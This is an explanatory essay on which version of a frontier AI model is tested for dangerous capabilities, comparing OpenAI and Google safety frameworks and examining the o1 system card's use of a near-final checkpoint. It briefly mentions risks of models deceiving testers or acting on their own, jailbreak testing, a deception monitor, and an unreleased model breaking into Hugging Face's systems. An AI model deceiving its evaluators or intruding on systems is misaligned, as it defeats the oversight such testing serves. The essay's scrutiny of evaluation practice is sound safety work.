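# Which version of an AI model is tested for dangerous capabilities, and when in its development

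## How a model changes before release, and what safety frameworks promise to test

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. The companies that build them test whether they could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by breaking into well-defended computer systems. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy that describes how they test for severe risks and what they will do if they find one.

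A model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, change throughout training, and engineers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Each test examines one checkpoint, and the result may not hold for the version that customers later use. When OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, for example, some of the published risk results came from a near-final checkpoint that received further training before release.

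### From pre-training to a finished assistant

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is a convenient example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with it, mentions several of the versions that existed during the model's development.

Its development began with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text. Anthropic drew on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Pre-training produces a base model, which has absorbed much of the knowledge that the final product will have but continues text instead of answering questions. Given a question about growing a virus, it may produce an answer, or it may continue the text with more exam-style questions. A low score at this stage is therefore weak evidence of low ability. The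 Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from an industry body of frontier developers, makes the same point about running benchmarks before fine-tuning.

At this stage, developers can use a cruder measure, the model's perplexity on a type of text such as scientific writing. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity falls as training proceeds, so developers can track progress continuously with it, but nobody can infer from it whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

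Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Anthropic describes this stage only briefly, as training towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives slightly more detail. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach its models to reason at length before answering, try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. It also uses post-training to teach them which requests to decline.

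Reinforcement learning can improve what a model can do with its knowledge, while safety training makes it more likely to refuse dangerous requests. Testing an early checkpoint can therefore understate the danger because the model cannot yet do the task, and testing the finished model can understate it because the model refuses.

A checkpoint, which Anthropic calls a snapshot, is a saved copy of the model's parameters. Engineers need checkpoints to resume training after a hardware failure or to go back when a change makes the model worse. A company can also start from one checkpoint and train it in two different ways, so the versions of a model may not form a single sequence.

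### One model, several versions to test

One of these side branches is important for safety testing: the "helpful-only" version that Anthropic keeps of its models, which lacks the training that makes the released model refuse harmful requests. A tester who sees only refusals learns very little about what a model is capable of. The Frontier Model Forum calls versions without this training low-refusal models and considers their use good practice, because a determined attacker may get past refusals with a cleverly worded prompt (a jailbreak) or a little extra training.

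The safety-trained model comes next. A product adds to it a system prompt, standing instructions that the user does not see, and often classifiers, separate filters that scan requests and answers and block some of them. Neither changes the model's parameters. Anthropic sold the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, for everyone, has strict filters in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1, for vetted customers, has looser ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next pair in November. Anthropic's September card uses the word "safeguards" inconsistently. One passage describes Mythos 5.1 as a model that "has no safeguards" and another as one with "more permissive safeguards", although the model had been through safety training.

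Capability tests are best run on a low-refusal version that has good tools and all the post-training that adds ability, and safeguard tests on the product customers will use. The base model isn't well suited to either. Testing the safety-trained model with its filters switched off is also useful because it isolates one layer of protection. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra this way, and cautions that they measure only that layer.

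Results can differ widely when only the safeguards differ, as an outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, shows. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers several variants built on one checkpoint: one with the filters disabled, one with no biological safeguards, and others with full production safeguards. SecureBio asked them for help in evading the screening that companies apply to orders for synthetic DNA. With production safeguards, every variant refused throughout. With the filters off, an early variant rarely refused, which meant that the filters had been producing nearly all the refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A claim about how the model behaves without filters, if based on either the early or the updated variant,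 would have been wrong for the other.

The low-refusal version is an imperfect substitute for the released model because its different training gives it different parameters, so the two can differ in more than how often they refuse. Anthropic found that the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks, but judged that the refusals did not significantly affect its conclusions. The company also suspects that some faults its testers saw, such as guessed figures for yields and doses, may be more pronounced in that version.

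The September card is also inconsistent about which version was tested. In the summary of its findings on catastrophic risk, Anthropic writes that all the evaluations ran on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several of the biological and chemical scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, and that the human testers generally used an "earlier (but representative)" one.

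### How a test result becomes a decision

A safety framework links test results to action through capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises more protection or a halt. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has collected the text of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). In the December 2025 version, METR counts twelve published frameworks, nine of which set capability thresholds.

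Capability evaluations inform these decisions, and the Frontier Model Forum sorts them by how directly they measure danger. In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model has a specific skill that experts think is an obstacle for would-be attackers, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The most realistic and most expensive kind is a threat simulation. For example, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the real task, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare the results.

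All of these depend on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Better prompts, software that lets the model run code or search the web, longer reasoning time and extra training can each raise a score substantially. In the framework text that METR quotes, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later extract. A high score shows that the ability exists, but a low score may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough.

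Anthropic's assessment of biological risk in Mythos 5.1 shows how a developer uses test scores to decide on protections. A model crosses the company's first threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, against an expert average of 0.221. When designing DNA fragments to get past order screening, it met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, while the lower of two alarm levels required all ten. Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1, treated it as if it did, and applied the corresponding protections, including real-time filters and security against theft of the parameters.

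The second threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it could stand in for one of a handful of world-leading specialists. Anthropic relied far more on judgement for this threshold than for the first. Biology experts gave the model a median usefulness score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of three chemistry experts likened it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third scored it 0. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the threshold, citing weak original ideas and errors that only an expert would catch.

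No published score would have settled the CB-2 question by itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the card for the next pair of models, agreed with the CB-2 decision but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He calls such determinations "a function of vibes" (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks and similarly found their commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or check whether it kept its word. The median framework scored about 18%, and a company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would reach only 54%.

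### Why testing takes time

Automated benchmarks are quick, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can finish a relative assessment within days. A bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive their candidate, and longer if the first findings call for more work. It takes longer mostly because experts have to probe the model by hand, others have to review the findings, and the team may need to improve its elicitation and start again. The Forum gives no duration for threat simulations but calls them extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them periodically rather than for every model. Outside testers also need time, and Belfield's *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes that companies disclose how many "weeks and months" their evaluators will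 have.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took eighteen days from first access to final report. The updated launch candidates arrived on the eleventh day, which left a week to test them, and OpenAI released the model four days after the report. Late changes like these are a problem because a thorough test requires a model that stays the same, while the developer wants to keep improving it until launch. Some developers have tried to address this by testing a nearby snapshot and then using automated measurements to confirm that later changes were small. The Forum's report, which represents the industry's view, describes these techniques as "not yet reliable".

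### The moments at which a test could be due

Before training, there is no model to test, so companies can only forecast its capabilities. They consider the planned amount of computation, improvements in their methods, and whether the training run is meant for a flagship product. If they expect a large jump in capabilities, they can change the training data or plan closer monitoring.

During training, a developer can run lightweight tests at intervals and check whether the results depart from the usual trend. Some frameworks have set the interval by effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and relied on a safety buffer to cover gains between tests. The Forum warns that it is hard to predict a model's final abilities from early snapshots.

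Next, the company's own staff start to use the model. How much testing matters at this stage depends on the danger. Misuse by people with few resources mostly requires wide access, the Forum argues, so testing for it can wait until release is near. The same reasoning does not apply to the risks that a model will take harmful actions on its own, deceive its testers, or have its parameters stolen by a capable state, because those risks exist as soon as the model does. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches its Critical threshold, whatever the plans for release. In cybersecurity, a model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A company can hardly follow this rule without testing before development ends.

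Models usually get a full assessment at external release. Later tests are still useful because users discover new prompts and tools, which may reveal abilities months later that nobody could draw out at launch. Developers also keep updating models that are already on sale.

International commitments leave most of this schedule to the companies. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed voluntary commitments that included publishing safety frameworks. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to assess risks across the AI lifecycle, including before deployment "and, as appropriate, before and during training". The qualifier "as appropriate" applies to assessments before and during training but not to those before deployment, and the text does not specify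 who decides what is appropriate or on what grounds. It also sets no interval between assessments, does not define deployment and does not specify which version of a model a company should assess.

The same document contains a stronger promise that is hard to reconcile with this one. Signatories commit to monitoring how close a model is to a threshold and, in the extreme, to not developing it at all if they cannot keep the risk below that threshold. A company that tests only at the end of training would not learn that it should have stopped until training was over.

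The Seoul text thus left developers to decide which version of a model to test, how often to test it during training, and whether using it inside the company calls for an assessment.

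## Which version the framework texts tell a company to test

A company can guard against releasing a dangerous model by testing the model it is about to release, or by testing an earlier, similar one and leaving a safety buffer. With the buffer, a low enough score on the earlier model makes it very unlikely that the newer one is dangerous. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about how AI companies keep their safety promises, drew this distinction in commentary on OpenAI's models.

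Suppose a score of 80 on some test marks the danger level, and the company expects training to add at most 15 points before it tests again. It should then set its alarm threshold at 65. If a checkpoint scores 60, the company can release a later version without testing it, provided the forecast holds. If training adds 25 points instead, the company releases a model that would have scored 85, without knowing that it has passed the danger level. Testing the final model removes the need for a forecast, but the company then has to fit all the work between the end of training and the launch.

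Stein-Perlman classed Google DeepMind's framework and Anthropic's first framework as using buffers, though as far as he knew Google had not yet worked out its thresholds and buffers. He thought a later version of Anthropic's framework kept only a weak form of this approach. OpenAI seemed to him to rely on testing the actual model.

Stein-Perlman's example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, reportedly after rushing the safety tests. Press coverage treated the lack of time with the final model as the failure. Stein-Perlman conceded that this need not matter, and that a company can skip testing the final model if it has tested a recent version and its buffer is large enough. But OpenAI had no such buffer, so its safety plan depended on testing the final model well. He later added that OpenAI's promise to evaluate all its frontier models, including at intervals during training, did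 not make clear whether it would test every final version. The ambiguity hardly mattered for GPT-4o, because OpenAI said it had evaluated GPT-4o itself.

OpenAI did have earlier evidence about that model. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company says it gave more than 100 outside red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) snapshots from different stages of training over several months before launch. With a buffer, OpenAI could have used early results in the release decision.

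There are two good replies to Stein-Perlman's concession. First, testing the released model directly makes for a simpler argument, because it doesn't require reasoning about how much the model has changed since the test. Second, how closely a "nearly finished" model resembles the final one depends on which training it still lacks. A model with 90% of its pre-training and all of its post-training would probably be very similar to the final one. But a real early version is more likely to have had, say, 80% of the pre-training and 70% of the post-training, and the missing post-training could matter a great deal.

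Even a company that tests the final model needs some buffer, because users may get more out of the model than the testers did. OpenAI cautions that elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the April 2025 text, Stein-Perlman objects that this caveat does not solve the problem, because the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound. He would get an upper bound by adding a conservative estimate of what better elicitation would achieve. If OpenAI won't delay its launches, he would also prefer a buffer to squeezing every test in before release.

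### OpenAI's "deployment candidate" and "appropriate checkpoint"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has separate rules for tests before release and tests during development. Before release, the evaluations should approximate the full capability that an attacker could extract from the "deployment candidate model". OpenAI doesn't define this phrase, but it most naturally means the version that the company plans to release when the test is run, though it may end up releasing a different one.

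OpenAI's framework also allows the company to test a version other than the candidate. It calls for a version that rarely refuses requests, which "may require a separate model variant". Testers should use the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's parameters, testers may also need to fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same.

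These are sensible ways to look for dangerous abilities, but the tested variant may differ from the candidate, and the candidate may differ from the release version. OpenAI promises only to "approximate" the candidate's capability, and doesn't specify how close the approximation must be.

For risks that could arise before release, OpenAI promises to "select an appropriate checkpoint" during development and apply its framework to it. The promise applies if the company's forecasts and threat models (its accounts of how harm could occur) justify treating the model as a potential severe risk at that stage. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

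Once that condition holds, the promise is firm, because OpenAI writes "will" rather than "may". But OpenAI also makes the forecast that decides whether the condition holds. It does not describe its forecasting method, how far ahead it looks, or how likely a severe risk must be to count as potential. It also gives no criterion for an "appropriate" checkpoint, so the word could cover the most capable one available or, arguably, one that the testing team happened to have ready. OpenAI promises to select a single checkpoint and states no duty to select another if training continues for months.

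If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework, has the final say. OpenAI says only that "we" choose the checkpoint, without specifying whether that means the group. The group reviews the results of the automated tests and can ask for what OpenAI calls deep dives, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies.

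The group is not independent of the people whose launches it reviews. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or the chief executive's designee) appoints its members and chair for one-year terms. Leadership also makes the final decisions and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. Stein-Perlman doubts that the group, the committee or the board would object to what leadership wanted, or succeed if they did.

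OpenAI's framework also covers "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". (A distilled model is one, usually smaller, trained on another model's outputs.) According to a footnote, a model that OpenAI has distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. But a company usually discovers an unexpected gain by testing for it, and OpenAI prescribes no check that would reveal one.

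Outsiders may not be able to tell which version OpenAI chose to test. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each category, its reasons for releasing the model, and any other context that was decisive. It may redact or summarise these disclosures. The list does not include the checkpoint that produced each result, so OpenAI could keep this promise without identifying the checkpoint.

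### The second OpenAI framework and the unfinished rewrite

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published another framework, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that the older one "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that models in scope go through automated evaluations "before deployment", but it doesn't specify which checkpoint or candidate is tested. Assessment "may" also take place during development and after release.

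OpenAI goes further on changes to a model after its assessment. For models under the EU's AI Act, it commits to updating its report to regulators if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed what the model can do. The release of an updated model may also prompt a lighter evaluation, but OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these. Every six months, it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if capabilities have not materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

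The same document partly addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint about the missing buffer. OpenAI promises to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk, and says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. OpenAI does not say how large a margin should be, or whether the margin covers training after the test as well as better elicitation.

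In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change the older framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had found preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it "will evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. It described new monitoring and security measures in detail, but did not say which version of a model it would test under the new rules.

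*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) described the rewrite as already in progress. Both that article and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) dated most of the document to 2023. This date is misleading for the clauses on testing, which OpenAI substantially revised in April 2025.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text of its framework by mid-November. On 1 September, it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold under the existing framework, and linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses that update's "Tracked Categories" and its High and Critical levels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day later, is a post about safeguards from research to external release, not a new framework. The April 2025 wording therefore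 still seems to determine which version OpenAI tests. OpenAI had expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra seems to have reached that level before the update.

### Google's comparison with the last assessed checkpoint

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) comes closer to the buffer design. Google writes that it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development, on "various checkpoints or versions of a model". This wording permits early testing but does not commit Google to testing any particular version.

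Google commits more firmly to a "critical capability assessment" before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. It compares the model with its capability thresholds, using tests it calls early warning evaluations, and tries to allow for the tools and computing power that people will probably combine with the model. The framework does not specify whether the assessed checkpoint must be the one Google releases. Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk external deployment, for example to a few trusted testers, if its governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable.

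A later version needs a new assessment only if it has either meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if Google believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. To find out whether a version meets these conditions, Google runs a lighter check on "various checkpoints" when a post-training run ends. The check uses the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may include short versions of the early warning evaluations.

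Google compares the new version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. Suppose a company makes five updates, each adding four points to some score. If it compares each update with the one before, it may see five minor changes and never run a full assessment. The fifth update is twenty points above the last assessed checkpoint. OpenAI's clause on "incremental updates" doesn't state a baseline, so either comparison would satisfy it.

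Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its most serious capability levels as an explicit safety buffer, so that a model should trigger an alert before it can reach one of those levels between full assessments. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. It does not state the size of the buffer or the rate of progress it assumes. A model that triggers an alert does not necessarily face new restrictions, because Google may decide that the danger is still distant and update the threshold instead.

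This design depends on Google correctly judging which changes are "material". General benchmarks could miss a gain in one narrow, dangerous skill, and the short dangerous-capability tests that might catch it are optional. The rule also fits updates to a released model better than changes made just before launch. If Google assessed a late checkpoint and then trained it further before its first release, it is unclear whether the released model would count as a "subsequent version" that needs checking.

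| Framework | Version tested before release | Rule for later changes | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | The "deployment candidate", or a variant of it | Covers updates with unexpectedly significant gains | None stated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Not specified | Optional lighter tests; updated report for EU models if the case for accepting the risk fails | "Appropriate safety margins", size not stated |
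| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Not specified | Comparison with the last fully assessed checkpoint | Alert thresholds, size not stated |

None of the three explicitly requires a test of the release version. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation and the timing of tests among the features that companies' frameworks share. METR describes timing as when and how often a company evaluates its models, but this description doesn't specify which saved copy the company uses.

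### Why companies want a choice, and how they could misuse it

OpenAI has a practical reason to keep the wording loose. According to its April 2025 text, advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less additional training than before, so the company can release better models more often. It therefore wants automated tests that keep up with frequent releases, and occasional deep dives to check that those tests still work. If only results from the exact release version counted, a laboratory study that took longer than the gap between two releases would never count.

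Early tests also leave time for repairs. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access, which left time to supply the updated variant before launch. Each repair changes what is being tested, so under a strict rule the testers would have to start again whenever the company acted on their advice. A company close to launch would then have a reason not to fix a fault.

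The most serious risks call for testing before the release version is ready. In early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still unreleased. OpenAI later explained that it monitored every use of the model with tools from 7 August. A test at the end of training would have come too late to prompt this monitoring.

The objection is that a company can choose a convenient version without breaking any clause. For example, OpenAI could test a late checkpoint thoroughly, find it just below the High threshold, give the model another few weeks of reinforcement learning, and release it based on the earlier result. The tested checkpoint would have been the deployment candidate at the time, and the tests would have approximated its capability. If OpenAI had no particular reason to expect a large gain, it could argue that the extra training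 required no new assessment. Google could do much the same by judging the change immaterial.

A company might do this in good faith, because it believes the last weeks of training changed little. But an outsider who reads only the framework and the published scores can't tell that company from one that stopped testing when it liked the result. Stein-Perlman thinks the April 2025 text is too weak to constrain OpenAI in any case.

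The arguments for flexibility are strong reasons to allow early testing, but much weaker reasons to let a company leave out information at release. A framework could allow tests on any checkpoint and still require the company to name the checkpoint behind each result, describe the training that followed, and run a quick comparison with the release version. The company would need to repeat the slow studies only if that comparison showed a significant change. Google already makes this kind of comparison between versions, though its framework does not commit it to publishing the result.

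## The o1 system card: risk tests on a near-final checkpoint

OpenAI named the checkpoint behind each group of o1's test results two weeks after it released the model. By then, readers of the system card had noticed that o1 did worse than its predecessor on several tests of dangerous capabilities, and an OpenAI employee had explained online that some of the scores came from an earlier version of o1.

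o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of thought before it answers. The first model of this kind, o1-preview, came out in September 2024. OpenAI released o1 itself on 5 December 2024 and published the card on the same day.

### The card of 5 December

In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had run risk tests throughout training and development, "including a final sweep before model launch". Two paragraphs later, on page 15, it described the tested model as "a near-final, post-mitigation model", where "post-mitigation" is OpenAI's term for a version that has had its safety training. The sweep could therefore be the final round of tests without covering the final version of the model, though most readers would take the first statement to mean that OpenAI had tested the model it was launching.

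OpenAI also warned that the production model might score differently, but it did not name the tested checkpoint or describe the training that followed. It labeled the tested model simply "o1" in the tables and charts.

The risk tests, which OpenAI calls preparedness evaluations, covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated o1 Medium for persuasion and for the weapons category, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy, the same ratings as o1-preview. Under the framework then in force, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or below once its safeguards were in place. o1 met that condition based on tests of a version that OpenAI did not release.

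OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024, which covered o1-preview, described its evaluations as applying to the whole o1 family. In the December card, OpenAI disclosed that it had first evaluated a near-final checkpoint of o1-preview too, and that the persuasion results for o1-preview now came from the deployed checkpoint. The persuasion section therefore compared the deployed o1-preview with a near-final checkpoint of o1.

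### Lower hacking scores than the older model

OpenAI tested o1's hacking ability on more than a hundred challenges from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. The challenges included attacking web applications, cryptography, and taking programs apart to find their weaknesses. For the collegiate and professional sets, OpenAI's specialist kept only tasks that needed real exploitation, such as chaining two or more steps, and that nobody could solve by copying a textbook example.

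OpenAI gave o1 the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing, and allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. The model had 12 attempts at each challenge, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The near-final o1 solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the collegiate ones and 13% of the professional ones, compared with 50%, 25% and 16% for o1-preview.

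| Test | Near-final o1 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, high-school level | 46% | 50% |
| Hacking, collegiate level | 13% | 25% |
| Hacking, professional level | 13% | 16% |
| Machine-learning competitions, at least a bronze medal within 10 attempts | about 24% | 37% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 40.9% | 41.3% |

OpenAI attributed most of the hacking gap to o1-preview's better instruction following. This is plausible, because a model that hacks through software tools will fail if it writes commands in a form the software can't run, however much it knows about hacking. Having 12 attempts helps much less if the model makes such errors habitually than if it makes them occasionally.

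The software-repair scores fit this explanation. o1 could not run code or edit files in that test, so OpenAI used a scaffold that did not require it to. The two models scored almost the same. In the machine-learning competitions, where the model worked as an agent, o1 scored well below the other model. The tests differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

If OpenAI was right, the hacking scores partly measured how well this checkpoint followed formatting instructions. OpenAI later disclosed that training after this checkpoint had improved that ability. The released o1 would therefore probably have scored higher, but the card includes no rerun, so the size of the gain is unknown.

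A moderate gain might not have changed o1's cybersecurity rating. o1-preview was also rated Low, so o1 could have matched its scores and still deserved the same rating. (The high-school challenges did not count towards the rating.) OpenAI published no score that marks the boundary between Low and Medium, so it is hard to know how much more o1 could have improved before reaching Medium. Its framework defined Medium by the help a model gives to human hackers, for example by cutting the time they need for key tasks by more than half.

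### Outside testers and the same weakness

Before o1's release, METR also tested what OpenAI calls "an earlier checkpoint" of the model. METR built agents around the model and gave them long tasks in virtual environments. With a simple scaffold, o1 appeared to do worse than a model that was already public. After METR adapted the scaffold, for instance by having the agent choose among six options at each step, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. It also beat the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Claude had only the simple scaffold.

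METR did not consider this a good upper bound on o1's ability. It judged that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model failed to use its tools correctly. METR also had no information about the tool formats OpenAI used in training.

Suppose an agent fails 60 tasks out of 100, and 70% of the failures are spurious. Those 42 failures are little evidence of whether the model has the underlying skill. A version without the fault might solve all 42 tasks, or it might fail some or all of them for genuine reasons. Its success rate could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 82%, which is a very wide range for a safety decision.

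The American and British governments' AI safety institutes had similar trouble. They tested an "early version" of o1 that had problems with calling tools and formatting its output (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. The American institute then gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges. o1 solved 18 of them (45%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%).

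OpenAI had found o1 worse than its predecessor at hacking, while the American institute found it better than the older models used for comparison. They used different challenges, so the results don't contradict each other, and a difference of four tasks is small. The British institute did not find o1 better. On challenges at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the technical report gives 46% for both o1 and the best comparison model. The shorter summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives 36% for o1 on the same tasks.

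US AISI and UK AISI were more careful than OpenAI about what their results covered. They noted that a version better suited to using tools might score higher, and said they were making no claims about other versions of o1. They also warned that the tested version lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. But elsewhere in the technical report they label it less carefully, as "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024".

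### The criticism and the reply

After the release, the analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways on OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, replied that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version, and was "not entirely sure" why the company had not communicated this better. In another thread, Roon said the preparedness results came from an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. According to Roon, the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

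Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), reproduced this exchange and argued that the problem was serious because OpenAI had released o1's system card alongside the model to establish whether it was dangerous, but the tests were run on a substantially weaker model. Mowshowitz sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December and asked which results reflected the released model. He had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of 13 December.

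Another user had asked Roon why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card. Roon answered that OpenAI had to write more of these cards because progress was so rapid, and that the preparedness evaluations were "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to showcase what they can do.

Roon's reply has some merit, because an outdated score does no harm if the safety buffer is large enough. But neither the reply nor the card stated a buffer large enough to cover the error. A test meant to certify safety should err towards overstating the danger, and testing a weaker checkpoint errs towards understating it.

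Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI's tests gave only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, when a safety decision needs an upper bound. Stein-Perlman later made the same objection to the April 2025 framework. Mowshowitz thought the hacking and autonomy tests had failed to bring out what even the weaker checkpoint could do.

Mowshowitz was concerned that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to rate a future model Medium when it should be High, and to release it on that basis. This seems to me the strongest part of his criticism, because it does not depend on o1 having been dangerous. He did not argue that o1 was likely to cause a catastrophe. He would not have been surprised if it deserved a Medium rating in more categories, though a High rating would have surprised him.

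### The note of 19 December

On 17 December, OpenAI launched an improved o1. Two days later, it added a section on the scope of testing to the card. In the revised card, OpenAI (2024) named two checkpoints, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release". The preparedness evaluations and the external red teaming used the near-final checkpoint. The other safety evaluations, such as those for refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and bias, used the release version, as did the tests of chain-of-thought safety and multilingual performance.

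OpenAI described the training between the two checkpoints as incremental post-training on the same base model, and said this training had improved how well o1 followed formats and instructions. It said it had "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable" despite these improvements. It did not explain how it had determined this, and it published no comparison of the two checkpoints on any risk test.

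The note confirms Mowshowitz's main complaint, since none of the published preparedness results came from the released model. But he was wrong about much of the rest. He had concluded that there was no proper o1 card apart from the outside red teaming, and he presumed that METR had tested the final o1. According to the note, many of OpenAI's own safety tests used the release version, while the outside testers had the near-final checkpoint. The first card had already disclosed that METR's checkpoint was an earlier one. Mowshowitz also wrote as if OpenAI had given no warning that the model in the preparedness tests was near-final, but the first card disclosed this in the sentence on page 15.

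The correction is partly bad news for OpenAI. On StrongReject, which tests resistance to known jailbreaks, o1-preview scored 0.84 and o1 scored 0.72. A higher score is safer, and the score reflects how well a model resists the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques for each prompt. Mowshowitz hoped that the real o1 had reversed this decline, but if the note is accurate, the real o1 was the model that scored 0.72.

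The note also fits poorly with other parts of the same card, so readers still can't always tell which version produced a particular result. OpenAI lists the chain-of-thought safety tests among those it ran on the release version, but later describes running its deception monitor on about 100,000 responses from o1-preview, and using o1-preview again to check whether summaries of the chain of thought contained harmful material. According to the note, all external red teaming was done on a single checkpoint, but the red-teaming section describes access to "various snapshots" between October and early December.

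It is even less clear whether the earlier results apply to the improved o1 of 17 December. In a footnote, OpenAI states that the card does not cover this model or any later update. But the note describes improvements between the near-final checkpoint and "the releases thereafter", in the plural, and applies the earlier results to those releases. OpenAI may have meant to include the 17 December model, or only the model of 5 December. Either way, the card contains no test results for the newer model, which was already available when OpenAI wrote the note.

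### What the December 2023 framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which OpenAI replaced in April 2025, applied to o1. It committed OpenAI to running evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training, including a round whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred.

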